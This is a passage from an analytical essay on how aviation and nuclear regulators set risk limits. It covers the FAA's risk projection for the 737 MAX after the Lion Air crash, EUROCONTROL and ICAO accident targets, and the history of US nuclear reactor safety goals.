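Suppose an average of 350 MAX airplanes each flew 3,000 hours a year during the seven months from December to July. At the crash rate implied by the FAA's projection, the fleet would have about a 2% chance of a crash and about four expected deaths. That is close to the control-program guideline of 3, but these inputs are too rough to show whether the FAA's own figure was above or below it. The same analysis could therefore show that the fault needed correcting and that waiting several months was nearly within the guidelines.

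The second crash came much sooner, on 10 March 2019. It involved an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX and brought total deaths to 346. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA grounded the MAX only after this accident.

At a congressional hearing that December, FAA Administrator Steve Dickson defended the decision not to ground the fleet earlier. According to Aerospace America, the agency had believed the emergency directive was enough for the time being. Dickson also said the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash. The House Transportation Committee rejected this because he said in a later written answer that, after the crash, the FAA knew a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down. Investigators had not finished their report, but the FAA knew enough to have ordered a redesign.

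The committee could not establish which senior FAA officials had seen the projection. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, said he was unfamiliar with its details but believed his staff had used the process correctly. He confirmed that the FAA had decided the software changes could wait.

The FAA's low estimate of the short-term risk is a better defence of the agency, but it depended heavily on one assumption about pilots. The engineers assumed that 99 crews out of 100 would respond correctly to a false MCAS activation within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). Fleet risk is proportional to the share of crews who fail, so if 10 crews in 100 failed, the same calculation would give more than 150 crashes.

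Boeing had evidence against such confidence. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and described the condition as "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee found no record that Boeing had told the FAA. One pilot's result can't establish a failure rate, but there were other reasons for doubt. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, later found that Boeing had expected pilots to respond within four seconds without accounting for the many warnings that would go off at the same time. The committee also cited a 2016 dissertation in which pilots needed 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after a startling event.

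The second crash is evidence that the rate was much higher than the FAA assumed, though a single crash can't establish what it was. On the same rough figures, the FAA's projection implied only about a 1% chance of another crash between 3 December and 10 March. If half of all crews had failed to respond correctly, the chance would have been 38%.

### The same design error in every airplane

Every 737 MAX had the same MCAS software, which a false reading from one sensor could activate. The MCAS error therefore affected every MAX that Boeing had delivered, unlike a bad batch of parts, which affects only the airplanes that receive them. Nobody expected the whole fleet to crash at once, because sensors fail at different times on different airplanes, but each new delivery added to the fleet risk. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more airplanes between the two crashes, which brought the fleet to 387.

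Engineers also have to handle a design error slightly differently in the formula, because it is present on every flight and so has no failure rate of its own. Under the draft FAA handbook, engineers should instead use the rate of another event in the chain. For the MAX, that event would be a false sensor reading. The chance of an unsafe outcome would then account for both how MCAS responds to the reading and whether the crew can recover.

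Any mistake in the estimate also applied to the whole fleet. If engineers estimate a separate failure rate for each of 100 unrelated parts, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel in the total. With one design, an optimistic guess about how crews respond to MCAS understates the risk for all 4,800 airplanes. A larger fleet increases the harm from that mistake without making the estimate more accurate.

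Certification should have dealt with this before the airplane entered service, since the rules forbid designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe. Boeing told the FAA in December 2018 that it had identified false data from one sensor as a possible failure but, based on engineering judgement, had left it out of its analysis of single and multiple failures. It had also completed that analysis before changing MCAS during flight tests, and had not repeated it. According to the House Transportation Committee, Boeing and the FAA both concluded that none of this had broken the certification rules.

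### The National Academies' criticisms

The National Academies accepted TARAM's basic structure, including its formulas and its use of both fleet and individual risk. Their main criticism was that the FAA compares a single best estimate with each guideline and has no proper method for handling uncertainty. For example, a best estimate of 0.01 for fleet risk passes the guideline of 0.02, but if the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.1, the evidence does not show that the fault is acceptable. In such cases, the National Academies suggested that the FAA collect more data or give more weight to backups and safety margins.

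This uncertainty hardly affected the decision to require a new design for the MAX, because the best estimate of the risk was already far above the guideline. It mattered much more for the decision to keep the aircraft flying in the meantime, when the estimated risk was close to the guideline and depended on how pilots would behave. The National Academies found no apparent mechanism in TARAM for assessing how reliably flight crews, cabin crews and mechanics perform in different situations. They recommended that the FAA collect data on this and consider calculating the effect of common-cause failures, which it had left to engineering judgement.

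The guidelines were also out of date. The FAA had derived them from accident data for 2002 to 2006 and had not updated the handbook in the decade after publishing it. If flying has become safer since then, an individual risk of 10⁻⁷ per hour is now more than ten times the average. The agency had begun a revision in 2015 but had not implemented any of the suggested improvements by the time of the review.

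The engineer who developed TARAM had recently retired, which left the FAA with one recognized expert on it. The agency had no regular training programme for the method and no documented process for independent review of the results. Most of the remedies cost little compared with an accident. The National Academies gave the FAA six months to designate several experts and a year to study how an independent review could work.

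The FAA also had no guidance on when or how to add up the risks from several faults in one type of airplane. TARAM accounts for the number of airplanes, but it applies the guideline to each fault separately. A type with 50 uncorrected faults, each with a fleet risk of 0.019, would pass all 50 tests and still have an expected total of 0.95 weighted events, equivalent to almost one crash that kills everyone aboard. The certification standard has the same weakness.

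### What the FAA has changed

In March 2025 the FAA released a revised handbook and policy statement for public comment, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025). The drafts would replace the 2011 versions. It is unclear whether the FAA had adopted them by October 2026, so the 2011 values may still be in use.

The draft FAA handbook keeps all three individual guidelines. For fleet risk, it uses 3 expected deaths for airplanes with at least 150 people aboard and 0.02 weighted events for smaller ones, and it drops the looser value of 0.04. This makes the test stricter for the largest airplanes, because the old guideline of 0.02 allowed 6 expected deaths with 300 people aboard.

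The draft also recommends that engineers recalculate the risk with higher and lower inputs when they are very uncertain, when an accident would be severe, or when the result is above two-thirds of the guideline. It specifically suggests doing this for assumptions about human reliability. But it advises varying only one or two inputs, and not setting every input to its worst value, because decision-makers might then focus on an unrealistic worst case. This only partly meets the National Academies' request for the combined effect of all the main uncertainties. The draft also tells engineers not to choose deliberately cautious estimates, because exaggerated risks could draw the FAA's limited resources away from more serious problems.

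The change most relevant to the MAX is a stricter guideline for preventing a second catastrophic accident on a passenger flight. While airlines carry out the initial response, the limit would be 1 expected death or 0.0067 weighted events, a third of the usual values. On the rough figures above, the MAX fleet would have taken about five months from 3 December 2018 to reach 3 expected deaths, but about seven weeks to reach 1. It would therefore have reached the stricter limit in late January 2019, before the second crash, although the FAA could still have let the airplane fly.

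The draft's instructions for adding up risk cover several possible outcomes of one fault, or one fault in several groups of airplanes, but still not separate faults in the same airplane type.

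## Air traffic growth and targets for the number of accidents

The FAA's fleet calculation covers one known fault at a time. Other aviation bodies have instead decided how many accidents in total would be acceptable in a year, forecast traffic, and worked backwards to the accident rate that airlines or air traffic controllers would have to achieve.

### Lundberg's case for counting crashes

Bo Lundberg, who headed Sweden's Aeronautical Research Institute, made an early argument for this approach in his 1962 lecture *Speed and Safety in Civil Aviation*. He believed that the industry was judging its safety by the wrong measure.

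By his figures, scheduled airlines killed about 1.1 passengers per 100 million passenger-miles, and that rate had shown no clear improvement since about 1953. He thought the risk was small enough for any one traveller to forget about it. A person could fly around the world about 3,700 times, which would take some 50 years in the air, before reaching what he called an even chance of being killed. (The chance would really be almost two in three, because that is the distance at which the expected number of deaths reaches 1.)

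The same rate meant about three fatal accidents per million flight hours, so one airliner in 33 would crash during a working life of 10,000 hours. Lundberg argued that the public responded to these crashes rather than to the statistical risk. About three quarters of Americans and 97% of the world's population had never flown, and he thought frequent news of disasters discouraged them from starting.

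He then projected air traffic about 50 years ahead. If the death rate stayed the same, accidents on scheduled flights would kill around 30,000 people a year early in the next century. Charter flights would bring the total to about 60,000, with three or four accidents every day serious enough to make headlines.

Lundberg wanted to cut deaths on scheduled flights from about 800 a year to 400 and keep them there. But he considered a constant number unattainable in practice, and he saw no point in a target that changed every year, because decisions about safety take 10 to 15 years to have their full effect. He proposed fixed goals about 15 years apart:

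| Year | Assumed traffic (billion passenger-miles) | Maximum deaths per billion passenger-miles | Deaths per year at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1980 | 450 | 1.0 | 450 |
| 1995 | 1,200 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 480 to 720 |
| 2010 | 2,500 | 0.25 to 0.4 | 625 to 1,000 |

The rate in 1962 was about 11 deaths per billion passenger-miles. Under these goals, deaths could still roughly double between 1980 and 2010, while traffic grew more than fivefold. Lundberg left open whether that would be acceptable.

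To meet the 1980 goal, Lundberg wanted engineers to divide the total permitted risk into "probability shares" for different kinds of accident. This resembles the apportionment behind the one-in-a-billion figure, except that he chose his total with the future number of deaths in mind. He doubted that the existing method of learning from each accident and preventing a repeat could do better than hold the rate steady, because things could go wrong in too many ways.

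Lundberg's claim about public confidence is plausible, but he had little evidence for it beyond alarmed comments in aviation magazines and some research on fear of flying. Fear may not fall in proportion to the number of crashes. In 1996 the Los Angeles Times' *Safety's Worst Enemy Is a Great Success Rate* reported that there had recently been about one major commercial accident a year, and argued that each one became headline news because there were so few. The death rate was then about one per billion passenger-miles, which was Lundberg's goal for 1980, yet readers could easily have thought flying was dangerous.

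Others in the industry told Lundberg that aviation had already found the best balance between safety and cost, and that most passengers would not pay for much more safety. He replied that fear was holding back the growth of air travel, so safer flying would bring in more customers. This supports a lower accident rate, but it does not show that the number of deaths should stay constant however many people fly, especially as every additional flight also benefits its passengers.

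### An 80% cut in the United States

American airlines faced the same problem in the 1990s. According to ISHN's *Workplaces can learn from commercial aviation*, the fatal accident rate levelled off early in the decade after falling for many years, while forecasters expected flying to double within 15 to 20 years. The industry worried that the number of accidents would also double and cause undue public concern.

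In February 1997 the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security called for the fatal accident rate to fall by a factor of five within ten years. It cited a Boeing projection that, at the existing rate, an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week by 2015.

In 1998, the Clinton administration set a goal for its Safer Skies initiative of cutting the accident rate by a factor of five, or 80%, by 2007. Oster, Zorn and Strong called the goal ambitious in Issues in Science and Technology. Meeting it would do far more than offset growth in flying. If the rate fell by 80% and flying grew by the 37% that the FAA forecast, the expected number of accidents would fall by 73% (0.2 × 1.37 = 0.27). Even if flying doubled, the number would fall by 60%.

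The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions, took on the goal for airlines. According to the FAA, fatality risk on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The original goal used a slightly different measure, the fatal accident rate, which counts a crash that kills one person the same as a crash that kills everyone on board. Fatality risk gives more weight to the second. The FAA also credits new aircraft and regulations for part of the improvement, so the figure doesn't isolate the team's effect.

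The goal applied to the country's airlines as a group, and no airline had its own share of the 80% to meet. The team relied mainly on its members to adopt safety measures voluntarily.

### How Europe turned a count into a rate

Europe set a numerical target for air traffic management (ATM), which includes air traffic control and the procedures and equipment that keep aircraft apart. The target is in ESARR 4, the safety requirement set out in *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001) by EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that coordinates European ATM.

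ESARR 4 limits accidents to which ATM contributes directly, meaning accidents that would not have happened without an ATM error or failure. The maximum for commercial aircraft is 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour, or one in about 65 million hours.

EUROCONTROL's *A Method for States to Determine National ATM Safety Minima* (2004) gives the steps behind the figure:

1. Take the yearly number of accidents, based on records for 1988 to 1999, and multiply it by the share to which ATM contributed directly. EUROCONTROL used 2%.
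2. Forecast the number of flight hours in 2015.
3. Divide the first number by the second.

As a formula:

maximum rate = (accidents per year × 2%) ÷ flight hours in 2015

The calculation divides past accidents by future traffic because the European strategy did not allow the number of ATM accidents to increase.

The 2004 guidance does not restate the accident count or the traffic forecast that EUROCONTROL used, but its other figures allow an approximate reconstruction. The accident rates in EUROCONTROL's *Draft Advisory Material for the Establishment of a Risk Classification Scheme* (2008) imply that aircraft flew about 12.2 million hours in 29 European countries in 1999. At EUROCONTROL's baseline growth forecast of 3.6% a year, that becomes 21.5 million hours in 2015. The limit would then allow 0.33 accidents a year, or one every three years. If this is 2% of all accidents, the total must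 have been about 16.7 a year:

16.7 × 2% ÷ 21.5 million = 1.55 × 10⁻⁸

This is only a check that the numbers are consistent, since 16.7 comes from working backwards. ESARR 4 also covered more countries than the 29. But the reconstruction makes it possible to see how much the limit depends on the traffic forecast. With the yearly number held at 0.33, EUROCONTROL's three growth scenarios give these results:

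| Growth per year | Flight hours in 2015 | Maximum accidents per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12.2 million | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2.5% (low) | 18.1 million | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3.6% (baseline) | 21.5 million | 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4.7% (high) | 25.5 million | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

If traffic grows faster than forecast, the limit will be too loose. EUROCONTROL suggested that countries without their own forecast should generally prefer the high scenario, which is the cautious choice.

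The choice of accident records also affects the target. EUROCONTROL's *Examples of Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application*, a draft on navigation projects, again aims to prevent any increase in the number of accidents. It starts from 129 fatal accidents to large Western-built jets between 1990 and 2002, and its illustrative limit for 2015 is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, about 60% higher than the figure in ESARR 4. The draft acknowledges that people disagree about where ATM begins and ends, which affects the share of accidents they attribute to it.

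The rate EUROCONTROL calculated does not change as traffic grows. At 3.6% growth a year, traffic doubles in about 20 years, so keeping the rate at 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ after 2015 would let the permitted number of accidents double by about 2035. Keeping that number constant requires recalculating the rate, and the 2004 guidance asked countries to review their figures regularly.

### Dividing the European limit

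The limit of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ applied to ATM as a whole, across Europe and within each country, not to individual hazards such as a radar failure. EUROCONTROL told countries that they might have to apportion it, for example by phase of flight or type of accident. Before making a change, an air traffic service provider had to verify that the change met the resulting safety objectives.

Countries could also use the method to calculate their own limits. For example, a country with one ATM accident in the 12 years to 1999 and a forecast of 1 million flight hours in 2015 would get a limit of 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour. That is more than five times the European limit, so EUROCONTROL would require the country to use the European one. A country whose own limit was stricter could use either.

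Some countries thought the number of accidents should not increase within their own borders, so they could not use the looser figure. EUROCONTROL's limit for Europe did not require this, because the countries' accidents would add up to that limit if every country just met 1.55 × 10⁻⁸.

Many small countries had no ATM accidents to count, so they could not calculate a limit from their own records. Adopting the European figure gave them a limit, but their own records still provided little evidence of whether they were meeting it.

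### What replaced ESARR 4

The European Union adopted ESARR 4's requirements into law in 2005 but left out the numerical target. According to EUROCONTROL, quantified targets were not yet "sufficiently mature for inclusion into legislation". The 2008 draft proposed a stricter target of at most 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour for systems in 2020. Unlike the earlier target, this one also counted accidents to which air traffic management contributed indirectly.

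Between 1999 and 2006, the 29 countries reported 40 accidents to which ATM contributed directly or indirectly, in about 108 million flight hours. That rate, 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, is 37 times the proposed limit. (The draft's printed rate for 2005 is ten times too low, given the two accidents reported that year.) EUROCONTROL presented the limit as a design target and said it had no mathematical link to the monitoring of safety in operation.

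The yearly counts were 1, 8, 9, 4, 1, 10, 2 and 5. They vary more than they usually would by chance if the underlying average were a steady five. Differences in how countries investigated and classified accidents may explain part of the variation, since EUROCONTROL warned that it was uncertain which accidents ATM had contributed to.

The EU later relied more on other measures. ASCOS, a European research project on aviation safety, describes indicators of how well service providers and national authorities manage safety and whether they use a common method to classify the severity of incidents. These indicators can improve or worsen every year, even in a country that goes decades without an air traffic management accident.

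Since 2020, Regulation (EU) 2017/373 has governed how providers assess changes to their systems. They choose and justify safety criteria for each change, generally to show that the system will be at least as safe as before. If "as safe" means the same risk per flight hour, the number of accidents can still grow with traffic.

EUROCONTROL's Safety Regulation Commission reported in 2011 that Europe had met its target for air traffic management accidents, according to AVIONEWS's *Eurocontrol*. But at the limit of 0.33 accidents a year, about 72% of years would pass without an accident. Even at three times that rate, about 37% of years would.

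### ICAO's target for mid-air collisions

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, has a separate target for collisions between aircraft en route. EUROCONTROL gives the limit as 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour for each of the three dimensions in which aircraft can lose separation (sideways, lengthwise and vertical), or 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ in total. Planners use the target to decide, for example, how close together parallel routes can be.

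Planners previously used a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour for sideways collisions over the North Atlantic. ICAO set a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁹ for en-route systems introduced after 2000, a fourfold reduction that is enough to offset a fourfold increase in flight hours.

With the rough estimate of 69 million flight hours a year used earlier, a total of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour would allow about one fatal accident a year. A collision between two airliners is usually counted as two accidents, so this means about one such collision every two years. The actual record has been better. EUROCONTROL found that only three large Western-built jets were in fatal mid-air collisions between 1990 and 2002, although there was less traffic then.

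Traffic growth increases the risk of collision more than most other risks, because each aircraft has more aircraft it could hit. If traffic doubles in the same airspace and aircraft follow random paths, about four times as many pairs could collide. The expected number of collisions quadruples, and the rate per flight hour doubles. Planners would have to halve the risk in each encounter to stay within ICAO's target, or cut it to a quarter of its original level to keep the number of collisions constant.

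Real aircraft follow routes, and controllers keep them apart, so the relationship between traffic and collision risk differs from place to place. But even keeping the collision rate per flight hour constant requires some improvement as airspace becomes busier, whereas keeping the engine failure rate constant does not, because an airliner's engines are no more likely to fail when more airliners are flying.

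### Whether safety has improved faster than traffic

Over the long term, the accident rate has fallen much faster than Lundberg expected. He estimated three fatal accidents per million flight hours. IATA's averages for 2021 to 2025 give about 0.09 per million flight hours if flights last two hours, which is roughly 35 times lower. The two figures cover slightly different groups of airlines, but that could explain only a small part of the difference.

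Deaths have fallen as well. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, IATA recorded seven fatal accidents in 2024, which killed 244 people on board. Lundberg had started from about 800 deaths a year and hoped to keep the number between 625 and 1,000 by 2010. Airlines now carry between 4 and 5 billion passengers a year.

The more recent improvement is smaller. IATA calculated that someone who flew every day would take 15,871 years on average to experience a fatal accident, which is one accident per 5.8 million flights. With seven fatal accidents in 2024, that rate implies about 40.6 million flights that year. At the 2012–2016 rate of one per 3.5 million flights, the same traffic would have produced between 11 and 12 fatal accidents.

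The fall in the accident rate since then would have offset traffic growth of about 60%. Traffic grew by far less, partly because the pandemic grounded many aircraft in 2021. The rate has therefore fallen fast enough to more than offset traffic growth so far, but the margin is uncertain. An average of six accidents a year over five years is only about 30 accidents, so the underlying rate could plausibly be a third lower or 40% higher than the observed rate.

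The number of accidents also depends on where traffic grows. The Flight Safety Foundation reports strong growth in Africa, Asia and the Middle East. Suppose two regions have 20 million flights a year each, one with 0.1 fatal accidents per million flights and the other with 0.3. Together they have eight fatal accidents a year. If traffic doubles only in the second region and both accident rates stay the same, the total rises to 14. Traffic has then grown by 50% and fatal accidents by 75%.

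Any target for the number of accidents must also specify which ones count. In 2024, the Flight Safety Foundation's Aviation Safety Network counted 15 fatal accidents among airliners of all types, more than twice as many as IATA. The industry would have met a limit of ten under IATA's count but exceeded it under the network's.

### Why a goal of zero is hard to enforce

ICAO's Global Aviation Safety Plan has the aspirational goal of zero deaths in commercial flying by 2030 and beyond. At 2024's traffic and the average accident rate for 2021 to 2025, airlines should expect a little over seven fatal accidents a year, and the chance of a year with none would be about 1 in 1,400. Airlines would need to reduce the rate to one fatal accident per 59 million flights, less than a tenth of the recent average, to have a 50% chance of such a year.

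An enforceable target requires a number that a company can meet and a regulator that can act if the company misses it. Under ESARR 4, a country could give a service provider part of the permitted risk, and the provider had to verify that a planned change met its safety objectives. ICAO's goal of zero leaves no permitted risk to divide among countries.

A fatal accident also would not show who had failed to meet the goal, since a crash can happen even when everyone has followed the rules. ICAO therefore uses the goal to guide safety planning, while national authorities enforce specific rules on matters such as aircraft design, maintenance and pilot training.

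## The US safety goals for nuclear reactors

American nuclear regulators once derived their limit for a single reactor from the number of reactors they expected the country to build. The goals they adopted in 1986 do not take that number into account, so the national risk can grow with every new reactor even if each one meets the goals.

### Planning for 1,000 reactors

In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, released an estimate that a very bad reactor accident could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The AEC polled experts and put the probability of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor-year, but admitted that nobody knew the true figure or ever would (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*).

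A congressional committee asked for an update in 1964. Planning Research Corporation, a contractor, used the little operating data available to calculate an upper bound of one major accident per 500 reactor-years, or two a year among 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, based partly on judgement, was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor-year, at least 200,000 times lower. The AEC's regulatory staff considered the estimates useless, and the agency never published the update.

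Until 1966, officials relied on the containment building around a reactor to hold in any radioactivity. Experts then recognised that the molten core of a large new reactor might break through it. Officials could no longer argue that an accident would do no harm outside the plant, so they had to argue that a harmful accident was very unlikely, which made probabilities harder to avoid.

Much of the debate concerned one kind of accident, the "anticipated transient without scram" (ATWS). A transient is an ordinary disturbance, such as the loss of the feedwater pumps, and a scram is the rapid insertion of the control rods to shut the reactor down. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, estimated that a scram would fail about once in 1,000 attempts. Since a reactor had such a disturbance about once a year, a country with 1,000 reactors could have a failed shutdown every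 year.

General Electric, which made reactors, put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called this "nonsense". Epler had included common-cause failures, such as a manufacturing defect that had disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

### One accident in 1,000 years

The AEC's staff set out their position in 1973 in a technical report on these accidents, WASH-1270. Ernst (1978), in *Draft Summary of ATWS Value-Impact Analyses*, gives the reasoning behind its number. The staff wanted a serious accident to happen no more than once in 1,000 years, and they assumed that 1,000 reactors would eventually be running:

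1 accident ÷ (1,000 years × 1,000 reactors) = 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year

They then allotted a tenth of this, or 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year, to failed shutdowns. EUROCONTROL later derived its limit for air traffic accidents in much the same way.

They were less clear about which accidents counted. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a serious accident in WASH-1270 was one that caused radiation doses above those in the siting rules (25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid). Ernst notes that people also read 10⁻⁶ as a limit on core melts, many of which would not exceed those doses. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's independent panel of experts, proposed the same number for accidents as harmful as the crash of a mid-sized airliner.

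By 1978 the NRC, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work three years earlier, expected closer to 500 reactors by 2000. Repeating the WASH-1270 calculation for 500 reactors would have doubled the allowance for each one. The staff instead recommended raising the allowance for failed shutdowns alone tenfold, to 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. Ernst's draft treats this as about a tenth of the total chance of an accident that exceeds the siting doses, which makes the total 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. With 500 reactors, that allows one such accident every 200 years instead of every 1,000.

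The staff still found that reactors needed changes. The NRC's *Anticipated Transients Without Scram for Light Water Reactors* (1978) estimated that each reactor would have six significant transients per year and that the rods would fail to insert in about 3 of every 100,000 transients. Multiplying these gives about 2 × 10⁻⁴ failed shutdowns per reactor-year, or 200 times the relaxed objective. A fleet of 500 reactors would have one such failure roughly every ten years.

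The same publication describes the origin of the one-in-a-million objective as unclear, only two months after Ernst circulated a draft containing the derivation. Both accounts may be partly right. In 1950, the AEC's advisers were worried about reactors that made plutonium for weapons and already wanted to see a probability of one in a million. The calculation with 1,000 reactors may therefore have justified a number that experts already favoured.

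### The first full estimate

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first comprehensive probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear plants. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led a team that traced thousands of possible accident sequences in two reactors and used fault trees to estimate how often the safety systems would fail. The team concluded that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, or a 1 in 200 chance each year of a core melt somewhere among the 100 reactors it expected by about 1980.

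This rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ is 50 times higher than 10⁻⁶, so existing reactors could not have met the WASH-1270 objective if it applied to core melts. But Rasmussen's team thought most core melts would do little harm outside the plant. They estimated that an accident killing ten or more people soon afterwards would happen once in 3 million reactor-years.

They also considered the chance of a meltdown in the year 2000 if the country had 1,000 reactors. Multiplying their rate by 1,000 gives 1 in 20 a year, but they rejected this calculation because they expected later reactors to be safer. They noted that cars and aircraft have generally had fewer accidents per unit as people built more and learned from experience.

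Aviation's record since then supports the general point, but Rasmussen's team did not say how large the improvement would be. To keep the national chance at 1 in 200 a year with ten times as many reactors, the average rate per reactor would have to fall tenfold in 25 years. Air travel has become about twice as safe each decade by the more favourable measure, which is less than a sixfold improvement over 25 years. If nobody improved the first 100 reactors, they would account for the whole 1 in 200, so the other 900 would have to add no risk.

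The study drew heavy criticism for its incomplete data and its comparisons with other risks, and in 1979 the NRC partly rejected it. That year a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered a partial meltdown. According to Wellock, the study had identified key weaknesses that led to the accident, and this helped restore its reputation.

### Where one in 10,000 came from

After Three Mile Island, the advisory committee and several industry groups proposed numerical safety goals. Most of the proposals would have limited the frequency of severe core damage to about 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, which is 100 times the WASH-1270 figure. Two linked this limit to the size of the fleet.

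The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, wanted to limit accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to about one every several decades across the expected population of reactors. At a rate of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, 250 reactors would have one such accident every 40 years on average.

General Atomics, a reactor company, based its limits on the projected life of the whole American nuclear programme. It judged that designers should prevent any identifiable injury to the public from accidents more frequent than 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. An accident with that frequency had about an even chance of happening during the programme, which implies a total of about 7,000 reactor-years, such as 175 reactors running for 40 years. Over that time, an accident with a frequency of 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year would have a 0.7% chance of happening, consistent with the company's claim that such accidents were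 99% certain never to occur.

The advisory committee's 1980 trial proposal justified 10⁻⁴ differently. The committee doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that melts were much rarer than this, given sabotage, earthquakes and other causes of multiple failures. It therefore proposed a separate limit on large releases of radioactivity after a melt, so that designers would have to work on containing accidents as well as preventing them.

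The committee also proposed limits on societal risk. Its goal was fewer than two delayed cancer deaths per 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, and its upper limit was ten. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant generating the same amount would kill 10 to 200 people. The limits were five times stricter for deaths soon after an accident. It also gave extra weight to accidents that killed many people at once, using a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2. If this is an exponent, one accident with 1,000 early deaths counts as much as about 4,000 accidents with one early death each.

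Even these societal limits were not fleet-wide targets, because the harm they permitted would grow in proportion to the electricity generated. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs all year generates nearly 9 billion kilowatt-hours, so the goal would allow up to about 175 expected cancer deaths a year from 100 such reactors and 1,750 from 1,000.

### The goals of 1986

The NRC proposed a policy statement in 1982, revised it in 1983 for a two-year trial, and adopted the final version in August 1986, four months after the Chernobyl accident. The final statement kept the trial version's two qualitative goals. The first is that individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from nuclear plants. The second is that nuclear power's societal risks to life and health should be comparable to or less than those of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly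 to other societal risks.

The 1982 proposal had also said that societal risks should be as low as reasonably achievable, but the NRC dropped this in 1983. The advisory committee had wanted such a rule so that plants meeting the limits would still have to make improvements if the benefits justified the cost.

Two quantitative health objectives accompany the goals. Each caps a risk from a nuclear plant at 0.1% of the risk that people already face. The last column below applies this percentage to the background risks in the *Reactor Safety Study*:

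| Harm | Whose risk | Compared with | Approximate limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death soon after a reactor accident | The average person within 1 mile of the plant | The risk of death from all other accidents, about 1 in 1,600 a year | 1 in 1.6 million a year |
| Death from cancer caused by the plant's operation | The population within 10 miles of the plant | The risk of death from cancer due to all other causes, about 1 in 600 a year | 1 in 600,000 a year |

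The cancer objective refers to a population, but it limits the average person's annual risk of fatal cancer from the plant to 1 in 600,000. The number of expected deaths it allows is therefore proportional to the number of people living within 10 miles. A plant with 10,000 people in that area could cause 0.017 expected cancer deaths a year and a plant with a million could cause 1.7, and both would just meet the objective.

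Earlier versions of the goals used a radius of 50 miles for cancer. The 10-mile radius protects neighbours better, because an average over 50 miles would include many people at low risk and so understate the risk close to the plant. But it leaves out more of the total harm, since a large release can cause cancers well beyond 10 miles.

Neither objective involves adding the risks of different plants. If the country had ten times as many plants, at the same limits and with similar populations nearby, the expected deaths would rise tenfold, and every plant would still comply.

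The 1986 statement contains one fleet-wide aim. The Commission (the NRC's five-member governing body) said it intended its regulatory programme to provide reasonable assurance that no severe core damage accident would happen at a US nuclear plant. As with the FAA's "not anticipated" test, the Commission did not say what probability would count as reasonable assurance.

### The core damage benchmark

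The 1982 proposal said that a large-scale core melt should normally be less likely than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. This did not become one of the health objectives but remained as a subsidiary goal for core damage. The 1986 statement also included a guideline that a large release of radioactivity should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. A reactor with a core damage frequency of exactly 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year would meet that guideline only if fewer than 1 in 100 core damage accidents led to a large release.

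The large-release limit is 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, the same figure the AEC had calculated for a fleet of 1,000 reactors. At that rate, a fleet of 100 would average one large release every 10,000 years.

The core damage benchmark matters because a plant could meet the health objectives even if its core damage rate were much higher than the benchmark. The *Reactor Safety Study* estimated that only about 2% of core melts would kill anyone soon afterwards. If each of those accidents killed a tenth of the people within a mile, someone living there would have a 1 in 500 chance of dying in any given core melt. The plant could then have a core melt every 3,200 years on average without exceeding the objective for early deaths. That is about 3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, three times the benchmark.

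None of these figures is a condition of a reactor's licence. The NRC wrote in 1982 that its staff should use the numbers alongside risk assessments and professional judgement, and should not substitute them for the regulations. A later NRC policy paper describes the goals as generic and not for specific licensing decisions. The NRC can use the goals to help decide whether its rules for all reactors are strict enough, but an owner does not break a rule just because a plant's estimated core damage frequency is 2 × 10⁻⁴.

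In August 1996 the advisory committee recommended that the NRC make the 10⁻⁴ benchmark a fundamental safety goal and use the goals to derive guidelines for individual plants. In 2000 the Commission refused to make preventing core damage a safety goal in its own right. A core melt that harms nobody off-site therefore counts against the benchmark but hardly affects the health objectives.

Commissioner Frederick Bernthal had already proposed fleet-wide targets in separate views published with the 1986 statement. Across the whole country, severe core damage should be expected no more than once in 100 years, and accidents with substantial off-site damage no more than once in 1,000 years. With 100 reactors, these targets equal 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. With 1,000 reactors, they would tighten to 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, and the second would match the WASH-1270 objective.

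### An 18% chance or a 45% chance

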